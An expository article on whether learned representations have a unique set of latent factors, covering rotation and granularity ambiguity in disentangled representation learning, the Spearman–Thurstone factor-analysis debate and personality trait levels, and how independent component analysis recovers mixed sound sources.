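# Whether a learned representation has one correct set of latent factors

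## What latent factors are and two ways they can fail to be unique

A latent factor is a hidden variable that helps explain observed data. Psychologists explain correlated test scores by abilities that no test measures directly. Audio engineers explain a recording by the separate voices in it, and machine-learning researchers train networks that compress an image or a sentence into a short list of numbers. In all of these fields, several sets of hidden variables may fit the data equally well, and it is then unclear whether one of them is correct or the choice is a matter of convenience.

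A program makes images of one coloured dot on a black background by first choosing the dot's position and colour, then painting the pixels. If each image is 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with three colour values per pixel, it consists of 12,288 numbers, but only the dot's position and colour vary from one image to the next. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe this kind of two-step process as a common assumption in the field. The process draws the factors z from a distribution P(z), then produces the observation x from P(x|z), or x = g(z) if the second step involves no chance. The variables that the process used are the ground-truth factors, and researchers know them only when the data are synthetic or labelled.

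A learned model has to infer the factors from the images. Its encoder f turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), called the representation. One common design is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress each input into a few noisy coordinates and reconstruct the input from them. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate responds to only one factor. This definition assumes that someone has already specified the factors.

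### Which variables, and how finely divided

Even with the number of factors fixed at two, different pairs can describe the dot's position. The obvious pair is the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y, measured from the centre. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives another pair, u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2, which locates the dot just as exactly.

The images may be equally consistent with both pairs. Suppose x and y are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Then u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. A model that samples u and v, then rotates them back to x and y before generating the image, produces the same images with the same frequencies. Psychologists argued over this freedom to rotate factors long before machine learning existed,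 and Locatello and colleagues proved that a similar freedom affects any model with independent factors, whether or not they are normal.

The same problem arises in trained networks. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) used images of a single blurred blob that varied only in position. An ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four coordinates, while a β-VAE, which penalises the information carried by the coordinates more heavily, needed only two. The penalty favours codes in which neighbouring points represent neighbouring positions, but the researchers noted that this alone would not keep the axes from rotating. They explained why axes line up with factors by adding a second pressure. Factors that contribute unequally to reconstruction need unequal shares of capacity, and a VAE can vary those shares only coordinate by coordinate. But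 horizontal and vertical position contribute about equally, and in the researchers' simplified model, which was given the true factors, the two received equal shares while capacity was low. The second pressure therefore gives little reason for the network to represent the blob's position with x and y rather than the rotated axes u and v.

Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, built horizontal and vertical axes into the network by giving the decoder, the half of a VAE that generates the image, each pixel's coordinates as extra inputs. They trained 15 copies on images of circles that varied only in position, and even the worst copy mapped the positions to an almost undistorted grid in latent space. A standard disentanglement score did not reflect this improvement over an ordinary decoder, because the score falls sharply when the grid is rotated.

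Sets of factors can also differ in granularity, which is how finely they divide what varies in the data. Someone sorting dots into boxes can treat colour as one factor with values like "dark red", while someone writing a drawing program may want hue, saturation and brightness as three. Watters and colleagues counted colour as three factors in a dataset of coloured shapes, for a total of eight. Fixing the number at three still leaves a choice between sets of variables, as with the rotated axes, because the intensities of red, green and blue would serve as well as hue, saturation and brightness. Watters and colleagues cite colour as a case where the right basis is unclear.

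The right granularity, or how many factors to include, can be undetermined even when every candidate is a measurable physical quantity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a resistor in a circuit, where instruments can measure ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature through R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a constant of the material. Ohm's law gives V = IR. Anyone who knows T and I can therefore calculate R and V, so a learner that finds all four quantities and a learner that keeps only T and I have both described the circuit correctly. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of granularity depends on the downstream task, meaning the later use of the representation, and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

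### Identifiability up to a class of changes

Some differences between representations are harmless, so anyone claiming that the data determine the factors has to specify which differences to ignore. In the usual definition, as stated by Joshi and colleagues, an encoder f identifies the factors up to a class of transformations 𝒢 if f∘g = h for some h in 𝒢, where g generates an image from its factors. This means that generating an image from a list of factors and then encoding it returns the original list transformed by h, and h is the same for every image.

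The table is ordered from least to most ambiguity. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) includes the signed reorderings and the rotations. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the block-wise class.

| Permitted change | Form | What it can do to the dot's factors |
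|---|---|---|
| Reordering and sign | zⱼ becomes ±z at another place in the list | List y before x; count x from the right edge |
| Rescaling each coordinate | as above, with any non-zero multiplier | Give position in millimetres instead of pixels |
| Mixing within blocks | each block passes through its own invertible map | Replace red, green and blue by hue, saturation and brightness; replace (x, y) by (u, v) |
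| Rotation of the whole list | z becomes Qz, with Q a rotation matrix | Mix position with colour, while all distances stay the same |
| Any invertible map | z becomes h(z) | Make every coordinate depend on all five factors |

The ranking is rough. Rescaling changes distances but rotation preserves them, so neither class contains the other. Block-wise mixing can distort the coordinates within each block arbitrarily, but it doesn't mix colour with position. Nelson and colleagues think the ambiguity in the top row generally can't be removed, since nothing about a scene determines whether to count from left to right or from right to left. In the bottom row, the claim means only that the encoder has lost no information.

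The choice of blocks determines how finely the definition divides the factors. Replacing red, green and blue with hue, saturation and brightness is harmless if colour is one factor with three coordinates, but it is a failure to identify the factors if colour is three of them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which deals with the features inside language models, defines a list of features as identifiable, within a tolerance, if every other list that fits the data is either the same list reordered and rescaled or a finer splitting of it. This definition covers both kinds of non-uniqueness but leaves the level of detail open.

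### Agreement between runs and agreement with the source

Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting weights. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed may yield a different representation. In March 2026 Nelson and colleagues distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Statistical identifiability means that independent runs reach the same representation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the variables that generated the data. Each property is defined up to a stated class of changes.

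Exact agreement is unrealistic for large networks, so the definitions allow an error ε. The statistical version compares the encoders f and f′ from any two parameter settings that both reach the lowest possible expected loss. The representations are statistically ε-nearly identifiable if, for every such pair, some permitted change h brings f′ to within ε of f on essentially every input, or ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε. The structural version compares every best-fitting f with the true factors u(x) instead of a second encoder, and requires some permitted h for which ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε. Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

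How closely two training runs agree depends a good deal on which class of transformations is allowed when aligning them. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and expressed the average mismatch as a fraction of the width of the representation space. The mismatch was 0.219 with reordering alone, 0.150 with a rotation and an overall rescaling, and 0.131 with a general linear map.

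Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If every run lies within ε of the truth after a rotation, any two runs lie within 2ε of each other after a rotation. The converse is false. Suppose the program chooses x at random and then a y that tends to be close to it, so that most dots fall near the rising diagonal. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance in the measured positions and then the direction at right angles to it. If x and y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the method returns the diagonal, with variance 1.8, and the perpendicular to it, with variance 0.2. With enough images, every run returns these same two directions, up to sign, so the runs agree but none recovers x and y. Whether this counts as failure depends on the class of transformations allowed, because u and v are correct up to rotation but not up to reordering.

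Nelson and colleagues give an example from ordinary statistics, in which analysts fit a straight line to data that come from a curve. Under the usual conditions there is exactly one best line, so every analyst with enough data reports the same slope, but none of them finds the curve.

Neural networks behave similarly when factors are correlated. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models on image datasets in which they had correlated pairs of factors. In one dataset, object size increased with viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on the strongest version of this correlation, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed size and angle in two coordinates. One coordinate followed the line along which size and angle increased together, and the other followed a shorter direction across that line.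 Improving a model's fit can also move it further from the true factors. Träuble and colleagues proved, under smoothness assumptions, that when the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent ones, it can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates are entangled.

### Inductive biases, tasks and probes

A learning method's inductive bias is what makes it settle on one solution among those that fit equally well. Examples include the heavier penalty in a β-VAE and the pixel coordinates that Watters and colleagues gave their decoder. Li and colleagues write the training objective as a sum, L + λΩ. L specifies what information the representation has to preserve, such as enough to rebuild the image. Ω imposes structure on the coordinates, such as sparsity or agreement with a chosen distribution, and λ sets its weight. For the dot, x, y and u, v do equally well on L, so any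 preference between them has to come from Ω or from the design of the network.

The downstream task may not supply one either. Researchers often test a representation with a probe, a small predictor trained on the fixed representation. A linear probe recovers the horizontal coordinate perfectly from u and v, since x = (u − v)/√2. Its success shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that any single coordinate carries it. Joshi and colleagues therefore warn that a linear-probe score cannot distinguish factors recovered individually from factors recovered as a mixture. The rotation also makes no difference to a task that starts with a linear step, though it does affect a rule that can use only one coordinate.

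### Factors in the world or factors for a purpose

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters. One view is that the world has factors and that learning should recover them. Locatello and colleagues summarise this view, before testing it critically, as the belief that a few explanatory factors generate real-world data and that algorithms can find them without labels. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related but bolder idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks improve.

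The evidence for convergence is weaker than it first appeared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in overall geometry disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights resemble one another more than trained ones do, so much of the similarity must come from shared architecture.

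Even perfect convergence between networks would not fully settle the choice between sets of factors, because rotation preserves every distance and every neighbour. If one network stored x and y and another stored u and v, any measure built from distances would score them as identical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a critique of the Platonic reading, sets out the argument behind that reading and reaches the same limit, that separately trained encoders with unlimited data and capacity end up the same only up to a rotation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object on philosophical grounds. An internal state that dogs usually cause may also occur when a horse stands in poor light, and we cannot tell from the similarity between two networks whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. They look to the state's function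 in the system for an answer, and they doubt whether one can assess content apart from any task.

That doubt is part of the opposing view, which holds that factors are relative to a description and a purpose. The resistor circuit is the clearest example. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) also supports this view. It aims to discover causal variables, but acknowledges that their granularity depends on the interventions, changes in the data and supervision available to the learner. For instance, an object may be represented as a single entity or as a collection of parts and properties.

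Believers in recovery can reasonably reply that some descriptions survive change better than others. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height, which rise together in any ordinary sample of people. A single "size" factor would summarise such a sample well, but a good model should be able to represent longer feet on a person of the same height, and should keep working when the mix of ages changes. By that standard, x and y are the dot's real factors if the drawing program has one slider for each. But the standard depends partly on the equipment. Some pen plotters have two motors coupled by belts so that either motor alone moves the pen diagonally. For a dot drawn by one of these machines, the variables that can change one at a time are u and v.

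## Mental tests: one general ability or several separate ones

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, later known as g, that contributes to every test. Louis Thurstone replied in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) that most sets of tests need several factors, such as verbal and perceptual ability, and that calling any one of them the general factor is statistically arbitrary. Their dispute involved both problems described above, since psychologists had to decide which variables to use and how finely to divide ability.

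### The model and the freedom to rotate it

Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a remainder:

x = Λz + e

Here x is one person's list of standardised test scores and z is a shorter list of factors. The remainder e holds whatever is unique to each test, including chance error. The entries of the matrix Λ, called loadings, give the weight of each factor in each test. If the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with e, and each has variance 1, the model implies that the tests have the correlation matrix

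Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix containing the variances of the unique parts.

We can replace Λ with ΛR and z with Rᵀz, where R is any rotation matrix, so RRᵀ is the identity. The predicted scores stay the same because ΛRRᵀz = Λz, and the correlations stay the same because (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1. Every rotation therefore fits equally well, and testing more people doesn't help to choose between them. This holds if the factors and remainders are normally distributed, because the correlations then contain all the information in the standardised scores. If the factors are not normal, the scores contain further information that can identify the rotation.

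In a simple example with four tests, two depend on verbal ability and two on spatial ability, each with a loading of 0.8, and the two abilities are unrelated. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right of the table.

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Mazes | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
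| Puzzles | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the original loadings, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and neither correlates with mazes or puzzles. The rotated loadings give the same correlations: 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 across the pairs. One psychologist could therefore report two separate abilities while another reported a general ability plus a tendency to be better with shapes than with words, and any set of scores on these tests would fit both reports equally well.

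The general factor in the table loads equally on all four tests even though the verbal tests have nothing in common with the spatial ones. A column of equal positive loadings is therefore weak evidence for a general ability. Positive correlations among all the tests would be better evidence, and real mental tests do have them. Thurstone accepted that these correlations made it legitimate to postulate a common factor of intelligence, but he objected to how Spearman's followers identified it.

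Spearman and his followers tested whether one common factor, g, was enough to explain the correlations among mental tests. If it is, then for any four tests r₁₂ × r₃₄ equals r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. Thurstone pointed out that investigators could satisfy this criterion by discarding the tests that broke it. They could also assemble several batteries that each passed, each with its own g, but the criterion would fail if they mixed tests from different batteries. Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used in support of Spearman and found a verbal cluster and a perceptual cluster. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat perception as the special ability.

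### Simple structure

Thurstone pictured each test as a point on the surface of a ball, with highly correlated tests close together. The correlations fix the distances between the points but not the direction of the axes, so in 1934 he recommended describing the clusters, which stay the same however the analyst turns the axes. He later proposed a rule for placing the axes, known as simple structure. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) summarises the rule as saying that each factor should have large loadings on one cluster of tests, and each test should load highly on only some of the factors. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) uses the term "perfect simple structure" for the strictest version, in which no test loads on more than one factor.

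To apply the rule, software first fits the model with whatever axes are mathematically convenient, then turns them to minimise a measure of how far the loadings are from being mostly zeros. According to *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022), the second step leaves open only the order of the factors and their signs, which is the most harmless class of changes. In the four-test example, the rule picks verbal and spatial ability, since half of those loadings are zero.

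Even if the scores really came from a general ability and a leaning towards shapes, the rule would still return verbal and spatial ability, with a perfect fit. Simple structure is an inductive bias, and it needs a justification from outside the correlations. Thurstone gave two reasons in 1934 for preferring such axes. Axes through the middle of the tests produce negative loadings, as in the contrast column, and he found it hard to make psychological sense of an ability that lowers a score. He also predicted, before there was evidence to test it, that the right axes would line up with independent genetic influences.

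Even when the loadings are fixed, the model does not determine each person's abilities uniquely. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces this problem to Edwin Wilson's review of Spearman's work. The four-test model has two factors and four unique parts, so each person has six unknowns but only four scores. The best estimate of verbal ability from vocabulary and reading captures 78% of its variance. Adding a random component that is unrelated to any test and supplies the other 22% produces a version of verbal ability that meets every requirement of the model. Subtracting the same component works equally well, yet the two versions correlate at only 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

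With twenty verbal tests of the same quality, the figure would be 0.95. Peeters shows that the ambiguity disappears completely only as the number of tests that fit the model grows without limit. Psychologists have disagreed about how to interpret it. David Bartholomew treated it as ordinary uncertainty about a person's position on one factor, while Michael Maraun held that many different variables satisfy the definition of the factor. Peeters thinks Bartholomew's view restates the problem without solving it, and connects the problem to a known failure of VAEs, in which the model's estimate of a coordinate carries no information about the input.

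### Keeping the general and the specific

A hierarchical model includes both a general factor and narrower ones. Schmid and Leiman (1957), in *The development of hierarchical factor solutions*, showed how to build such a model from correlated factors. *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* describes the usual steps, which are to fit the first set of factors, rotate them while allowing them to correlate, extract a second-order factor from their correlations, and convert the result into loadings on the tests.

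Suppose verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5. Tests from different pairs then correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. A second-order factor with a loading of √0.5, or 0.71, on each ability accounts for the correlation between them. Each test's loading on this general factor is 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. Half of each ability's variance is left over, so each test's loading on the remainder of its own ability is 0.8 × √0.5, which is also 0.57. The conversion therefore produces three uncorrelated factors: a general one, a verbal remainder and a spatial remainder.

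The equal split was a choice, however, because the correlation of 0.5 fixes only the product of the two second-order loadings. Loadings of 1 and 0.5 would fit as well as 0.71 and 0.71, and would make the general factor verbal ability itself. The verbal tests would then load 0.8 on the general factor and not at all on a separate verbal factor, while the spatial tests would load 0.4 on the general factor and 0.69 on a factor of their own. All the correlations between tests would be unchanged. Current software still offers the choice behind Thurstone's objection to Brown. A function in the statistics language R lets users equate the general factor with the first or the second group factor, and according to R Documentation's *schmid {psych}*, it then issues a message that the model is not really well defined. A third ability would usually remove this particular freedom, because three correlations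 can determine three loadings.

The Schmid-Leiman method also forces all tests of one ability to have the same ratio of general to specific loadings, because the general factor affects the tests only through the narrower abilities. Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, proved that such solutions are a constrained special case of hierarchical models. A bifactor model, which has one general factor and a layer of group factors, drops the constraint and lets each test have its own general and group loadings. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that result in more than 90% of comparisons for batteries of mental tests. Some advantage is automatic, since a model with fewer restrictions cannot fit worse before any penalty for its extra parameters. The result is a reason to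 doubt the fixed ratios but has less bearing on whether g exists.

Under stronger assumptions, the data can determine the whole hierarchy. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, assume that one factor loads on every variable and that the factors directly beneath any other factor split its variables into separate groups. They prove that, under further conditions on the loadings, no other hierarchy with the same number of factors gives the same correlations, apart from changes of sign. Each factor needs at least three variables, or seven if it has factors beneath it, so the four tests above are too few. A factor also can't have just one factor beneath it, because the two could then rotate into each other.

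The theorem does not remove the freedom to rotate. Rotating a hierarchical set of loadings preserves the fit but usually destroys the pattern of zeros, so the assumption that the zeros are nested is what fixes the axes. In simulations where that assumption held, with ten factors in four layers, the method of Qiao and colleagues recovered the exact hierarchy in 86% to 99% of runs, depending on the number of variables and people.

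They also tried the method on a questionnaire about Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Its 24 items were meant to measure six narrower traits. The method produced ten factors in four layers from the answers of 1,655 British adults in their thirties. Trust, altruism and sympathy fell under one intermediate factor, and morality, cooperation and modesty under another. Two of the modesty items were almost unrelated to the general factor, with loadings of −0.09 and 0.06. Because the method fits only hierarchies, this result is not evidence that Agreeableness is organised as one.

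### How many factors

Thurstone could calculate the number of factors exactly if the data had no error. The smallest number of uncorrelated factors that reproduces the correlations is the rank of the correlation matrix, after the analyst replaces each 1 on the diagonal with the share of that test's variance due to common factors. Chance errors generally raise this rank to the number of tests, so the analyst has to decide which discrepancies between the observed and reproduced correlations are small enough to ignore.

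Thurstone made such a decision about personality. He asked 1,300 people to think of someone they knew well and underline which of sixty adjectives applied. From the 1,770 correlations among the adjectives, he concluded that five factors were sufficient. The remaining discrepancies had a standard deviation of 0.069, somewhat more than the average standard error of 0.052 in a sample of the correlations, so a stricter analyst might have added a sixth factor.

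Different rules for choosing the number of factors can disagree even without sampling error. A popular rule keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue, the variance in the tests along that direction, is greater than 1, the variance of a single test. If the cross-pair correlations in the four-test example rise to 0.4, the eigenvalues are 2.44, 0.84, 0.36 and 0.36, and the rule keeps one factor. But a single factor cannot produce these correlations, because Spearman's criterion would require 0.64 × 0.64 to equal 0.4 × 0.4. With enough people, a statistical test of fit would reject the one-factor model. The rules disagree because the eigenvalue rule is meant to give an economical summary, while the test of fit checks whether the model reproduces the correlations. The test of fit also tends to lead to more factors as samples grow, because smaller discrepancies become detectable.

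Researchers still face this problem. *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the TOGETHER Family‐Reported Experience Measure* describes a questionnaire about how nurses involve the families of hospital patients. The rules for choosing the number of factors gave different answers, and none of the solutions with one to nine factors had a clear simple structure. A four-factor solution fit acceptably, but the researchers rejected it because too many questions loaded on several factors. They settled on a general factor and two specific ones, partly because this solution was easier to interpret.

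The number of factors also depends partly on which tests the analyst includes. In Thurstone's list, the adjective "talented" had little in common with the other 59, and almost 60% of its variance was reliable but specific to it. He planned to add similar adjectives the next time. If those adjectives correlated with "talented", variance that had counted as unique to one word would become a new common factor, even if the people described stayed the same.

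Personality researchers now work at several levels. One widely used scheme divides each of the Big Five into six facets, and another has ten intermediate traits. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, who devised the thirty facets, conceded that the choice of specific facets seemed "somewhat arbitrary". Some researchers now study even narrower traits, called "nuances", each of which may be measured by a single questionnaire item. Many items show agreement between raters, stability over time and heritability even after researchers remove what the items share with broader traits. *Nuanced HEXACO* considers the possibility of hundreds of valid nuances and treats studying them as compatible with using the broad traits as summaries.

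### Broad and narrow traits as predictors

If correlations among the items can't settle the level, perhaps usefulness can. An employer with time for twenty questions could use them all to measure one broad trait, or measure five facets with four questions each. If every pair of questions correlates at 0.3, the standard formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the twenty-question scale and 0.63 for a four-question one. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser called this trade-off between breadth and precision the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma.

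The debate that followed was mostly about prediction. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, argued that broad traits may be preferable for predicting overall job performance, which is itself broad. Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson (1999), in *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, argued that measures of single narrow traits are always preferable. Judge, Rodell and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Representations of the Five-Factor Model of Personality in Predicting Job Performance*, pooled 1,176 correlations from 410 samples with about 406,000 people. Their results supported a hierarchy of five, ten and thirty traits, and particularly the importance of the thirty narrowest.

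A common compromise is that the best level depends on what one wants to predict. This is right when a single factor is used as the predictor, as the original four-test example shows. Suppose performance in one job depends only on verbal ability, and performance in another depends equally on verbal and spatial ability. Performance in the first job correlates at 1 with the verbal factor and 0.71 with the general factor, while performance in the second correlates at 0.71 with the verbal factor and 1 with the general factor.

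Real traits can behave in the same way. *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* compares how well Agreeableness and Compassion, one of its facets, predict two self-rated tendencies.

| Outcome | Agreeableness | Compassion | Agreeableness, corrected | Compassion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Perspective taking | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

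The corrected correlations allow for measurement error, which affects short facet scales more. The reversal remains after the correction, so the facet's lower reliability does not explain it. However, the facet's large advantage for empathic concern is less impressive than it looks, because feeling concern for others is close to what compassion means.

The compromise does less well when researchers compare whole sets of traits. In *The finer details*, Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022) predicted 53 self-reported life outcomes for 6,126 people, fitting their models on one part of the sample and testing them on another. The Big Five explained 16.6% of the variance on average, facets 18.0% and individual items 20.9%. Removing what the items shared with the facets and broad traits did not reduce the items' predictive power. *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (Mõttus, Bates and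 colleagues, 2022) reports a wider gap for ten outcomes, with the median variance explained at 4.2% for the broad traits, 5.9% for facets and 9.7% for items.

The breadth of an outcome appears to be a poor guide to the best level for predicting it when one can use a full set of predictors. Stewart and colleagues describe a study by Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus of over 8,000 people in Britain, in which items predicted 37 of forty outcomes better than the broad traits did. The items' advantage was similar for broad and narrow outcomes. Stewart and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which items added nothing significant to the prediction of life satisfaction, which is what one would expect if broad traits were best for predicting broad outcomes. But Seeboth and Mõttus suggest that life satisfaction may depend on so many nuances that each effect is too small to detect.

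The items' success is partly mathematical. A broad score is usually a sum or average of item scores, so a linear model given every item can reproduce any prediction that a linear model could make from the broad score, and with unlimited data it can never do worse. In a small sample, errors in estimating dozens of weights may cancel this advantage, which is why testing the models on separate samples matters. How finely to divide personality for prediction therefore depends on the number of people available as well as on the outcome.

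A linear model that uses every factor predicts equally well whichever axes we choose, so we can't use prediction to choose between them, as with the dot's rotated coordinates. Verbal and spatial ability together predict performance in both imaginary jobs perfectly, and so do the general factor and the contrast together.

Someone who wants to change an outcome may need a different level of trait from someone who wants to predict it. Neuroticism correlates with body mass index, but Stewart and colleagues cite research in which two items about eating, both from the Impulsiveness facet, accounted for the link. The broad trait would still help somewhat to predict weight, but a programme to reduce anxiety would target the wrong part of the trait.

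## Mixed signals: when the original sources can be recovered

Factor analysis leaves the axes free to rotate because it uses only correlations, and if the factors are normally distributed there is nothing else to use. Recorded sounds are rarely normal, and engineers use this to separate voices. In the standard example, from Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker:

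x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

or x = As for short. The engineer has the recordings x but knows neither the weights A nor the voices s. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers both by assuming that the voices are statistically independent, so that the value of one at any moment gives no information about the other, and that at most one of them is Gaussian, or normally distributed. The basic model also ignores echoes, delays and noise, and needs as many microphones as voices.

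### Whitening, then one angle

Suppose the recordings are x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, and each voice has variance 1. The recordings then have variances 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. The engineer can estimate these three numbers without knowing the weights, and the first step of ICA, called whitening, uses them to produce two uncorrelated signals with variance 1. One way is to divide x₂ by √5, subtract 1.4 times x₂ from x₁ to remove the part that is correlated with x₂, and divide what is left by √3.2. This gives

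w₁ = 0.89s₁ + 0.45s₂
w₂ = −0.45s₁ + 0.89s₂

which is the original pair of voices rotated by about 27 degrees.

If the whitened signals are w = Bs and the voices are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix of w is BBᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so B must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The engineer started with four unknown weights and now has one unknown angle. As in factor analysis, variances and covariances can't determine that angle.

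The second step finds the angle that makes the recovered signals least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent signals tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so a mixture of two voices usually looks more Gaussian than either voice alone. One measure of how far a signal is from Gaussian is kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal, negative for one that spreads evenly over a range, and positive for one that is mostly quiet with occasional peaks, as speech tends to be.

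Suppose each voice has a kurtosis of 3. A rotated signal y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ then has a kurtosis of 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 2.04 for w₁. As the engineer turns the axes, the kurtosis varies between 1.5, when the voices contribute equally, and 3, when y is a single voice. The signal at right angles to y is then the other voice. In practice, a few extreme samples can dominate an average of fourth powers, so Hyvärinen and Oja recommend measures that grow more slowly than the fourth power.

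This step fails if both voices are Gaussian. Their joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², so a plot of the whitened signals is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and the kurtosis is 0 in every direction. A single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones causes no problem, because only rotations between Gaussian sources are undetectable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) points out that ICA can be seen as a way of choosing the factor rotation. Simple structure favours rotations with many zeros, regardless of how the data were produced, whereas ICA uses the non-Gaussianity in the data and finds the true sources if its assumptions hold.

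The recordings don't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Either voice can be listed first. A loud speaker with small weights gives the same recordings as a quiet speaker with large ones, so researchers set each source's variance to 1. Reversing the signs of a voice's waveform and its weights also leaves the recordings unchanged. These ambiguities, listed in the first two rows of the earlier table, rarely matter.

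ICA returns a result even when the data have no independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja note that it then finds the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Two engineers could therefore agree on the directions even if neither had recovered a singer's voice.

### Why arbitrary nonlinear mixing defeats ICA

An overloaded microphone distorts sound, so a more general model allows the recordings to be any smooth, invertible function of the voices, x = f(s). Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They published a fuller treatment in 1999.

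In one of their constructions, the engineer keeps the first recording unchanged and calls it source one. To get source two, the engineer takes each reading of the first microphone, collects all the moments when it occurred, and ranks the second microphone's readings at those moments from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A reading of 0.5 at the second microphone might rank at 0.9 when the first reads −0.2, and at 0.4 when the first reads 0.3. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first reading is, so the rank is independent of the first recording. No information is lost, because the second recording can be recovered from the first recording and the rank. The two are a valid pair of independent sources, even though "source one" is still a mixture of two people talking. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an absurd case, since any observed variable could count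 as an independent component.

Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear function can give a signal any distribution. The engineer could stretch each true voice separately until it was Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The resulting signals would be independent and have the same distributions as the true voices, yet each would depend on both speakers. Even knowing those distributions in advance would not rule out this solution. Locatello and colleagues' theorem on image models uses a similar construction.

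### Information that restores the sources

One remedy is to use changes over time. *Publications*, Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, describes a 2016 method by Hyvärinen and Morioka as their first nonlinear ICA method with a proof that it recovers the sources. The method divides the recording into segments in which the voices behave differently. For instance, the first speaker may be loud in one segment and the second in another. It then trains a network to identify which segment each sample came from.

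This works because the rotation trick requires a round cloud. In a segment where the first voice is louder, the cloud is stretched along the first axis, so rotating it would make the two signals correlated. A false solution has to produce independent signals in every segment, which is impossible if the segments are numerous and varied enough. For d sources that are Gaussian within each segment, *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) puts the requirement at more than 2d segments, which means at least five for two voices. Segments in which both voices become louder by the same factor would not help, because the cloud would stay round.

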